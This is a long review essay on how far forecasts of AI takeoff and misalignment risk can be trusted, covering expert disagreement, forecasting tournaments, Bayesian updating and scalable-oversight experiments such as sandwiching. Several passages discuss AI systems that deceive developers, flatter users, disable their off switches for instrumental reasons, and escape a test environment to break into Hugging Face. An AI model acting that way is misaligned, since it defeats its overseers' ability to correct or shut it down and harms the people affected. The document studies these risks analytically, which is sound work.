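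These figures are the companies' own, and they mostly measure what goes into research. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would have 6.7 times its human research labour, but nobody outside the company knows whether its research has sped up by nearly that much. The study of GitHub programmers found a large gap between the amount of code they wrote and the number of releases. Sarma and colleagues add that more automation may be needed to keep up the current pace. In the model above, with k at 2.5, a company would need 2.5 times as much research effort for each successive doubling to keep the doublings a year apart. Outsiders could therefore see a huge rise in AI labour at that company without any acceleration.

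It would be more informative to watch whether progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research, after adjusting for extra compute and staff. Companies have the data but may not want to share it, and compute has been growing so fast that its effect would be hard to separate from the effect of automation.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that this possibility should be taken seriously. The best systems now complete research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks that took seconds in 2023. The paper argues that AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success and is what AI companies know best. It also acknowledges that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

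This is good evidence that AI is taking over AI research, and people can keep checking it. It is much weaker evidence about an intelligence explosion, because none of it measures how quickly research gets harder or how much progress is possible with limited compute. Clear measures of success are also less common in research than in benchmarks, and TasteVal's tests without visible scores suggest that models may do worse without such measures.

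### Earlier technologies as substitutes for missing cases

If there are no past cases of takeoff, forecasters can look for the closest parallels in the history of other technologies. The economist Robin Hanson used the timing of earlier technological revolutions to argue that another is due. Armstrong and Sotala propose testing such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the model would still have held. Hanson's model did poorly because it conflicts with many plausible beliefs about how much of history was luck. If the industrial revolution depended on some accident of European religion, for example, its date can't be part of a regular pattern. Moore's law did much better, since it seems to need little more than a market economy and the absence of a great catastrophe.

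Chip companies, however, helped make Moore's law come true by planning their investment around it, much as OpenAI's researchers made their training runs predictable. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore's remark that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it. Forecasts of human-level AI may be self-fulfilling too, since an early date attracts money and talent, but they can also provoke regulation that slows progress.

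Technology sometimes advances abruptly. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima weighed about four tonnes and exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, thousands of times more for its weight than any earlier bomb. It is much harder to say how often such jumps happen, because the count depends on which measures a historian follows, and a list that starts from famous inventions will contain far too many. Unlike seismologists counting earthquakes, historians have no agreed definition of a jump and no instruments that record the small ones.

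A jump in one measure is also different from a technology that speeds up its own improvement. Computer chips are probably a closer match for such a technology. Engineers have used computers to design new chips for decades, so better chips have helped to produce better chips. Growth was still steady rather than explosive, even though the industry kept spending more on research, which suggests that chip research got harder about as fast as the tools for it improved. But people still did much of the work, and the argument for a fast takeoff concerns what happens when they no longer have to. A forecaster can reasonably use the history of chips to estimate how a partly automated feedback loop behaves. Using it for a fully automated loop assumes that removing the people changes nothing, which is the point in dispute.

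## Whether superhuman systems would be misaligned

The speed of takeoff would matter much less if the resulting systems did what people intended. Researchers also disagree about whether they would, including the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, while Yann LeCun thinks the risk is close to zero.

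*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects second-hand guesses of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, ranging from 0% for LeCun to about 50% for Hinton and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), there is no standard way to calculate such a number, and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation. The number also combines several questions, so someone who thinks superhuman systems would probably have the wrong aims could still give a low figure because they expect people to contain those systems. But differences of definition can hardly explain a gap between 0% and 50%.

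The split is weaker evidence against the three men's judgment than it looks, because skilled people often disagree too. If three researchers each answered a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another, they would split two to one 48% of the time. Three people answering by coin toss would split 75% of the time.

Because distinguished researchers are split, a distinguished record can't settle the question. Anyone who relies on the record has to trust both sides. Going with the majority helps only if the researchers are better than chance at this kind of question, which nobody has been able to check. They earned their records by designing neural networks, where they could soon see from an error rate whether an idea worked. Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how little that experience can help with a different question.

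### What surveys of researchers add

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of those invited. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and people could always switch them off. Others saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

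The people who knew least about AI safety research were the least worried. Among those who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things, such as resources and staying switched on.

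Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But people who are already worried are also more likely to read the research. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field had recruited through a fellowship in the subject, and they would know the vocabulary whether they had worried first or read the research first. Some of the links are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks were overstated.

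Field also ran a small experiment, giving each person one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention catastrophe. None of the texts changed opinions much. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, because the reading took less than five minutes and, with about 22 people per text, Field could have detected only a large effect.

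Researchers' answers also depend on the survey question. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from 2024 and found that only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. In an AI Impacts survey cited by Field, roughly 40% gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. These results are compatible, since a researcher can think disaster is possible and worry more about misinformation, which is already a problem. But some respondents may have had no estimate before taking the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such probabilities, because doing so treats them as having special knowledge of the future.

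### The first critical attempt

Yudkowsky argues that researchers cannot learn by experience whether superhuman systems would be misaligned. His *AGI Ruin*, published by MIRI in 2022, is the best-known statement of this view. Developers can learn from their mistakes with weak systems because those mistakes are survivable. At some level of ability, however, a system with the wrong aims could kill everyone. Developers therefore have to succeed at alignment, which means giving a system the aims they intend, on what he calls the "first critical try". He does not think alignment is impossible, and would expect people to solve it if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries.

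Yudkowsky's argument also requires that lessons from weak systems do not carry over well enough. Developers cannot train a system on lethal mistakes, so they have to train it in safe conditions and hope that it still behaves well in dangerous ones. Some problems, such as a system deceiving its developers, appear only once the system is capable enough, and several could appear together if abilities jump suddenly. Researchers can try to bring problems out early, for instance by giving models deliberate flaws or having weak models supervise stronger ones. Yudkowsky replies that they would have to foresee the right problems, reproduce them in the right form and find solutions that still worked in more capable systems.

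He sees a similar gap in the feedback that a system gets during training. Training corrects false beliefs about the world because they lead to bad predictions, but it may not correct slightly wrong aims, since a system with such aims may still get every training example right. He concludes that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour will.

If Yudkowsky is right, each year without a catastrophe before the first critical attempt should barely change anyone's mind, because pessimists and optimists both expect the world to survive weaker systems.

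### Where trial and error fails

The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives more ordinary reasons why developers might not learn from their mistakes. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022), he describes a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages. The programmers remove the messages and leave the errors, so the executive sees fewer problems while customers have just as many. Wentworth thinks training AI on human approval creates a similar problem, because it rewards a system for mistakes that people overlook.

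Developers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator. The design works, but nobody thinks to ask whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. An AI adviser could warn them, but they might be unable to judge the warning. Suppose one adviser told a medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder that it would explode, and another told him it gave visions of distant places. He could not tell which was right.

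His historical example is leaded petrol, whose effects on the brain took decades to show up at scale. It illustrates slow feedback well, but the problem was not hidden. Lead additives killed several American refinery workers in 1924, and public health researchers soon warned against selling the fuel, so people had valid cues but did not act on them.

The GPT-4o update of 2025 matches the executive's story more closely, since OpenAI rewarded replies that users had approved and the model began to flatter them. But OpenAI noticed within days, because flattery is easy to see once someone looks for it. Wentworth argues that people will probably survive if trial and error works, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. That is sensible advice, but we can't infer from it how likely those cases are.

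### Smaller failures as warnings

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that there will be a first critical attempt but argues that developers can learn useful things before it. Training favours systems that do impressive things, so it should select against systems that hide their abilities. Before any system can do something catastrophic, others will therefore have done something slightly less impressive. Developers also keep training as systems improve, so they need not move from safe to dangerous conditions in one leap. Christiano thinks they can study deception in advance too and, if they solve it, find the problems it would have hidden.

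He is far from confident that this will be enough, and *The Economics of p(doom)* lists him at about 50%, alongside Hinton. He expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face fits his account fairly well. OpenAI had learned something about monitoring from a smaller failure that came first, but it had missed earlier signs. Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because he is worried about the problems that don't appear early. How many of those there are depends largely on how gradually abilities grow, so this dispute depends partly on the one about takeoff, which is also unsettled.

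### Whether the estimates can guide policy

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction deserve weight in public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a theory or a good record. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no reliable theory, and that a good record on other questions helps little because nothing shows that the skill carries over.

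They also think several groups are likely to overestimate the risk. People often go into AI research because they believe it can change the world, and in the safety community a high estimate can signal commitment. Commercial interests could push other researchers towards low estimates, so we can't tell from bias alone whether the average estimate is too high or too low.

Their argument undermines an estimate of 0.1% as much as one of 10%, and a government that does nothing is also acting on an assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor respond in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) by favouring resilience, meaning defences that limit the damage whatever goes wrong. In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that stopping the spread of dangerous AI relies on a single chokepoint, while resilience spreads defences across society.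 They also expect AI to affect the economy slowly, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulators. That would leave time to correct faults as systems spread.

But slow adoption does not protect anyone from a system that causes harm before its release. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly objects that impacts may be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse. This forecast also concerns something without precedent, so it deserves some of the same caution.

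### Current systems and thought experiments

Steinhardt, who ran the benchmark contest, distinguishes an Engineering approach to these risks from a Philosophy approach in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). The Engineering approach is to start from problems in present or past systems, including small ones that could get worse. The Philosophy approach is to consider what very advanced systems would be like in the limit, using thought experiments even if they would be implausible for today's systems.

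He defends a role for both. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he argues that increases in scale have repeatedly produced qualitative changes, so experience with current systems can mislead. For example, people had discussed machine learning since the 1950s, but it became a dominant approach to AI only in the 1980s and 1990s. The forecasters in his contest seem to have made this kind of mistake when they greatly underestimated progress on MATH. So do the AI safety researchers who were surprised that training on insecure code could make a model praise Hitler.

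Thought experiments have a mixed record too. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold without enormous computers, a doubt that faded after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. But Christiano points out that Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group instead of a large industry, and wrongly predicted that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson. These examples come from people on opposing sides, so they don't show how often each approach works. But they suggest that thought experiments are more useful for establishing what is possible than for predicting who will do it, when and in what order.

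### Arguments that anyone can check

Some people who distrust experts' dates for human-level AI put more faith in conclusions about how such systems would behave, because these rest on arguments that anyone can check. Instrumental convergence is a good test of this. Suppose a system values only completing its task, which it will do with probability p if it keeps running. There is a chance q that its operators switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is (1 − q)p. If it disables the switch, at a cost of c, its result is worth p − c. It therefore does better by disabling the switch whenever

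qp > c

With p at 0.8 and q at 0.1, the system gains from disabling the switch if the cost is below 0.08. The calculation doesn't depend on the task, and following it requires no experience with neural networks.

But the system in this example has no goal except its task. If training has also given it an aversion of size d to disabling switches, it will disable one only when qp > c + d. The algebra doesn't determine how large d will be in a real system, or whether it will persist as the system becomes more capable. Both depend on what training produces, and to predict that, people still rely on the sort of judgment that the argument was supposed to replace.

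Longer arguments also have more places to fail. If an argument depends on five independent steps, each 80% likely, the chance that all of them hold is only 33%. Christiano makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's reasoning on how training carries over to new situations, which he finds roughly right in many places but too sloppy to support conclusions several steps away. The same arithmetic can favour the pessimists, because if there are five independent ways for things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 67%. Checking each step does not settle whether the argument is better described as a chain or as a list of separate dangers.

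Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about a great deal, but both accept that good behaviour in training does not reveal a system's aims, because systems with many different aims would have a reason to behave well there. Both have looked for flaws in this conclusion, so it deserves more trust than either one's overall probability of misalignment.

### What safety theorists can judge

AI safety theorists know the arguments better than most machine learning researchers, but they have no more feedback on whether superhuman systems would be misaligned. Yudkowsky writes that the safety field lacks "a recognition function to distinguish real progress". If he is right, his own sense of which approaches are hopeless is also unchecked. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky's record is impossible to assess because many of his predictions apply only at some later stage. He also thinks that if Yudkowsky had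 made concrete predictions over the previous ten years, Yudkowsky would have lost a lot of them to people who think more like Christiano.

A safety theorist who proposes a way to train a system safely may learn within a day that a colleague has found a flaw in it. This kind of feedback should build some skill at spotting how plans can fail. Christiano compares theorists to mathematicians, who may develop good intuitions about theorems from years of writing proofs, and who settle disagreements with a proof. He gives ten difficulties from a report by his own research group and thinks about half of them overlap with Yudkowsky's list. The two had discussed these questions before, so the overlap is not independent confirmation, but it suggests they are seeing some of the same problems.

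Researchers can find a flaw more easily than they can judge whether anyone will ever fix it. MIRI tried and failed to mathematically describe a system that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down, and Yudkowsky counts this failure among his reasons for pessimism. Christiano thinks the failure is weak evidence because few people have worked on the problem and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established sciences routinely solve.

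### The comparison with human evolution

Human evolution is the closest precedent. Natural selection favoured whatever helped people pass on their genes, but people do not make that their goal, and many use contraception. Yudkowsky calls human evolution the only known case in which an optimising process produced general intelligence, and says the mismatch appeared late, when technology advanced much faster than natural selection could respond. He expects AI training to fail in a similar way, producing systems that seem to have the right aims until their abilities suddenly grow.

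The comparison with human evolution shows that selecting hard for one result need not produce a creature that wants that result, but one case can't show how often this happens. If only one in twenty such processes went wrong, there would be a 5% chance that the single case we know of was one of the failures. Whether evolution failed in our case is also open to dispute, because humans have so far passed on their genes well enough to number more than eight billion.

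Training also differs from natural selection in ways that could be important. Developers can choose the examples, test a system in situations they invent, and stop training. Christiano therefore prefers the comparison with animal breeding. He thinks that people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably have both traits across the present range of human ability, and that careful breeding might work far beyond that range. Dogs are some evidence for this, since they are much friendlier to people than wolves are. But no breeder has worked with animals smarter than people, so the evidence from breeding doesn't extend to superhuman systems.

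## Does short-run accuracy show whom to trust on long-run risk?

Nobody can yet score forecasts about superhuman systems, but people can score the forecasters on other questions. If those who expect disaster predicted the next three years better than sceptics did, that would be some reason to take their view of the next eighty more seriously. The most direct test of this idea is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half specialists, forecast the risks to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as many smaller developments that would be settled within a few years.

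*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers online in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of specialists, and they argued about the questions again. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts.

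Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run, and that neither side's arguments moved the other much in four months. They find the continued disagreement less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when a wrong answer is unlikely to embarrass them soon. They also note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the other participants were.

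The first part of that pattern also fits Yudkowsky's argument, in which the world survives every system until one crosses a threshold. Someone who sincerely believed this could make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. The overestimate of what other participants believed is harder to defend, because their actual beliefs are known.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other signs of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* On four AI questions, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what happened:

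| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, as most forecasters of benchmark scores have done, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Dividing the experts' probability for each of the four results by the superforecasters' and multiplying the ratios gives about 65. If the results were independent, they would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But if a single advance produced all four, they would amount to one piece of evidence with a ratio between two and four.

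The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may reflect knowledge of AI, or only a general tendency to expect technology to advance quickly, which happened to be correct for AI in those years.

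Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

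### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants did not lean towards either optimism or pessimism.

How much this tells us depends partly on how well 38 questions measure skill. The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, had much more data. One of its participants, discussing *The forecasting proficiency test*, says it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell forecasters apart reliably. With fewer questions, luck accounts for more of the difference between two people's scores, and there is no reason to expect luck to correlate with their views about the year 2100.

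A simple model shows the size of the problem. Call the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill the reliability, R. With n questions of similar quality,

R = n/(n + k)

where k depends on how much luck each question involves. Suppose that 100 questions give a reliability of 0.8, which makes k equal to 25. Then 38 questions give about 0.60, and four give about 0.14. Luck shrinks the correlation that researchers observe to the true one multiplied by √R. If skill and long-run pessimism really had a correlation of 0.3, it would look like 0.23 on 38 questions and 0.11 on four.

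With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. On these assumptions, the tournament had about an 86% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 between general short-run skill and beliefs about long-run risk. A test that used only the four AI results above would have had about a 30% chance. The resolved questions included some other AI indicators, which would raise that chance a little, but AI results tend to move together, which would lower it. The near-zero correlation is therefore decent evidence that good general forecasters do not favour one side, but poor evidence about people who are good at forecasting AI.

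Forecasts of unlikely events also provide little evidence of skill. Suppose one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 5%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, a difference of 0.0024. The two groups' forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad would score 0.835 and 0.955, a difference about fifty times as large. A few surprises can therefore determine who looks skilled on a plain Brier score.

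A correlation can also miss a real benefit of skill. Suppose the true risk is moderate, and that inaccurate forecasters are as likely to be far too high as far too low, while accurate ones cluster near the truth. The correlation between accuracy and pessimism would be zero even though the accurate forecasters were much better guides. To detect this, researchers would have to compare the spread of opinions within each accuracy quartile as well as the median. Even a tight cluster wouldn't prove much, because accurate forecasters may share assumptions.

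The resolved AI questions may also have been the wrong ones for judging whom to trust on long-run risk. The superforecasters' long-run views depend somewhat on the pace of AI. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 when asked to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Someone who has underestimated benchmark scores should therefore probably raise their estimate of the risk. But quadrupling an estimate that starts at a fraction of a percent leaves it far below the pessimists', so most of the disagreement must concern something other than how fast AI improves.

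### Eight weeks of argument about AI

*Improving judgments of existential risk*, written before the tournament's results were out, lists ten challenges for this kind of forecasting. The first two are the trade-off between rigour and relevance and the difficulty of writing incisive questions. For example, a question about next year's MATH score is rigorous but may have little relevance to extinction, and nobody can score a question about extinction itself in time. Any useful questions lie between these two.

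In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 11 sceptics of AI risk were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recruited through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community, so they do not represent experts in general. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

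Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours in that time and the concerned participants 31. Much of the small change in estimates had little to do with the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the continued disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

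The two groups made some similar forecasts. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics gave 2450 as the date when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, while the concerned group gave 2045. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI, such as a large fall in population or well-being, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, and about whether people could cope in the meantime. Concerned participants also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly.

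Each group then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about 2100. Progress on many AI abilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were not strong cruxes for either group. This makes the 2022 tournament less useful for settling the disagreement, because the AI questions its forecasters have answered best or worst so far are mostly about abilities.

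One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics were not persuaded by theory but said a real demonstration would raise their estimates, while the concerned group would be less worried if years passed without one. But the participants' answers implied that learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

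People could also disagree about how to interpret this crux. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post asked whether an AI "avoids shutdown" if it can rent servers from several cloud companies and restart itself when one copy is switched off, or only if it can break into secure private computers, which is much harder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a test environment, but that doesn't show whether they could have survived a serious attempt to shut them down.

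### How a 2030 answer should change a belief about 2100

An invented example shows why the answer to even a good question closes little of the gap between two people's views. A pessimist thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, and a sceptic thinks there is a 1% chance. In 2030 an independent evaluator will announce whether any AI system can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Both think the chance of a "yes" is 60% if AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 and 30% if it will not.

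Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a probability in the light of evidence, works on odds:

new odds = old odds × P(answer if catastrophe is coming) / P(answer if it is not)

A yes doubles the odds (60/30). The pessimist's odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of 33%, and the sceptic's rise from 1:99 to 2:99, about 2%. A no multiplies the odds by 40/70, which lowers the pessimist's probability to 12.5% and the sceptic's to about 0.6%.

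The pessimist and the sceptic have both reacted correctly, but after a yes they are 31 percentage points apart instead of 19. The pessimist's odds were about 25 times the sceptic's before the announcement, and they remain so whether the answer is yes or no. Evidence that two people interpret in the same way multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds doesn't change.

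Now suppose the sceptic thinks a yes has only a 5% chance if no catastrophe is coming, perhaps because such abilities strike them as science fiction. A yes now multiplies the sceptic's odds of catastrophe by 12 and raises their estimate from 1% to about 11%, while the pessimist's still rises to 33%. The gap in odds shrinks from 25-fold to about fourfold because a yes surprises the sceptic much more than the pessimist. But the sceptic gave a yes only about a 6% chance, so they expected their estimate to stay near 1%.

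The arithmetic is reliable, but the 60%, 30% and 5% are guesses because there are no past cases to count. A forecaster who uses Bayes' rule here replaces one judgment that gets no feedback with two others that also get none. This can still help, because the smaller judgments are easier to argue about and may expose an inconsistency.

### Questions built to be informative

Whereas the collaboration asked people who disagreed to find questions together, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three skilled generalist forecasters one at a time. They first asked each person for the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100. Then they asked for events that would change that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. Some events were conditional,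 for example on an earlier event having happened, so the possibilities formed a branching tree. McCaslin and colleagues turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the result.

Eight superforecasters then estimated, for each question, how likely a yes was and how a yes or a no would change their view of extinction risk. These answers give the question's value of information, which is roughly how much the forecaster expects to learn from the answer. The value is low if the event would greatly change the forecaster's view but will almost certainly not happen, or if it is likely but would change their view little.

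McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 platform questions. Among questions with an answer by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions about 2050 to 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but with so few questions that difference was not statistically significant.

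"Nine times as informative" is a smaller gain than it sounds, because the platform questions were so uninformative. McCaslin and colleagues express each question's value as a percentage of the maximum possible. The best platform question, on whether an effort to align superhuman AI would succeed, scored 0.28%. Their own best question, on whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 without an effective response, scored 6.34%. A yes would be informative, but only after the deaths had occurred. Their best question for 2030 scored 3.55%. It asks whether AI systems somewhere will do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year, or keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election.

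The scores also depend entirely on what the raters expect to believe later. If a superforecaster wrongly thinks that AI revenue has a lot to do with extinction, a question about revenue will score well. Eight people made these ratings quickly, and all of them were relatively sceptical about AI risk, while all the experts were highly concerned. McCaslin and colleagues therefore cannot tell whether the two groups preferred different questions because of their training, their forecasting skill or their existing opinions. The superforecasters favoured questions about concrete harm, while the experts were more interested in whether anyone had succeeded in aligning AI. The sceptics and the concerned participants in the collaboration had split in much the same way.

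The method is also laborious, taking more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully worded questions to produce a handful of good ones. Popular questions on public platforms are often popular because people care about the answers, and nobody wrote them to help predict anything else.

### What the 2030 questions can test

The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that human-level AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence. The answer also depends on one philosopher's opinion. Other questions cover the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, American spending on computer research, and the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking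 for work.

Humanity's survival until 2030 will not be much evidence of whom to trust on long-run risk either. The superforecasters gave AI a 0.0001% chance of causing extinction by then. Even if a pessimist had put the chance at 2%, survival would favour the superforecasters by odds of only about 100 to 98.

Once the 2030 answers are known, researchers can check whether the people who did best on questions about the first three years also did best on questions about eight. If not, there would be little reason to expect any of them to be reliable about 2100. Lasting accuracy would be encouraging, but the period from 2030 to 2100 is nearly nine times as long as those eight years, and the pessimists think the important changes will come then.

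McCaslin and colleagues also suggest asking their raters for new estimates in 2030, once the answers are in. The raters have already written down how a yes or a no should change their estimates. If a rater said that a certain event would triple their estimate but leaves it unchanged after the event, they have either learned something else in the meantime or never meant what they said. Researchers can also watch whether people's peers change their minds, which was one of the most informative cruxes for both groups in the adversarial collaboration.

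## Using weak supervisors to stand in for humans

Researchers who want to control superhuman systems need to know whether their methods work before 2030, when forecasters get their next answers. Developers now train an assistant partly by asking people to rate its replies and teaching it to produce the kind they rate highly. This works as long as people can tell a good reply from a bad one. If a system wrote a million lines of complicated code, nobody could say with confidence whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run.

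Developers can't practise on a system that outperforms people at everything, because none exists, and if Yudkowsky is right, they may have to pass the first real test. Researchers have therefore looked for a proxy they can check now. They let a weak supervisor train or question a stronger model on a task whose answers somebody else knows, and then compare the results with those answers.

### Sandwiching

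*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) begins with the example of GPT-3 giving health advice. The model had absorbed far more medical text than most people someone might ask on Reddit, but it tended to reply like a random internet user. Cotra wanted to know how people without medical training could get its best advice. She left out systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go better than any person, because the result of each game already provides a reliable training signal.

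In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into an experimental design. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so the design is called sandwiching. The non-experts try to make the model reliable without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. When the non-experts are convinced they have succeeded, the experts score the result. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and start again. The researchers aim for a method that would work the first time, with no experts to correct it.

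The design also tests the non-experts' confidence, since they must decide when they are finished before they learn whether they were right. After enough rounds, researchers would know how far to trust people's sense that a model is behaving well, at least on tasks of that kind.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simpler experiment in which people could chat with an AI assistant but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered exam questions from MMLU. Another had five minutes to answer questions about a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it, so they had to rely on the assistant. People with the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided.

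Only five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions each. Bowman and colleagues dropped the best person from each group. On the exam questions, that person scored 84% without help, compared with 57% for the other four. Dropping the top scorers makes sense because the experiment needs non-experts, but it also removed the people with the least room to improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have found that the benefits of combining people with AI depend heavily on the task.

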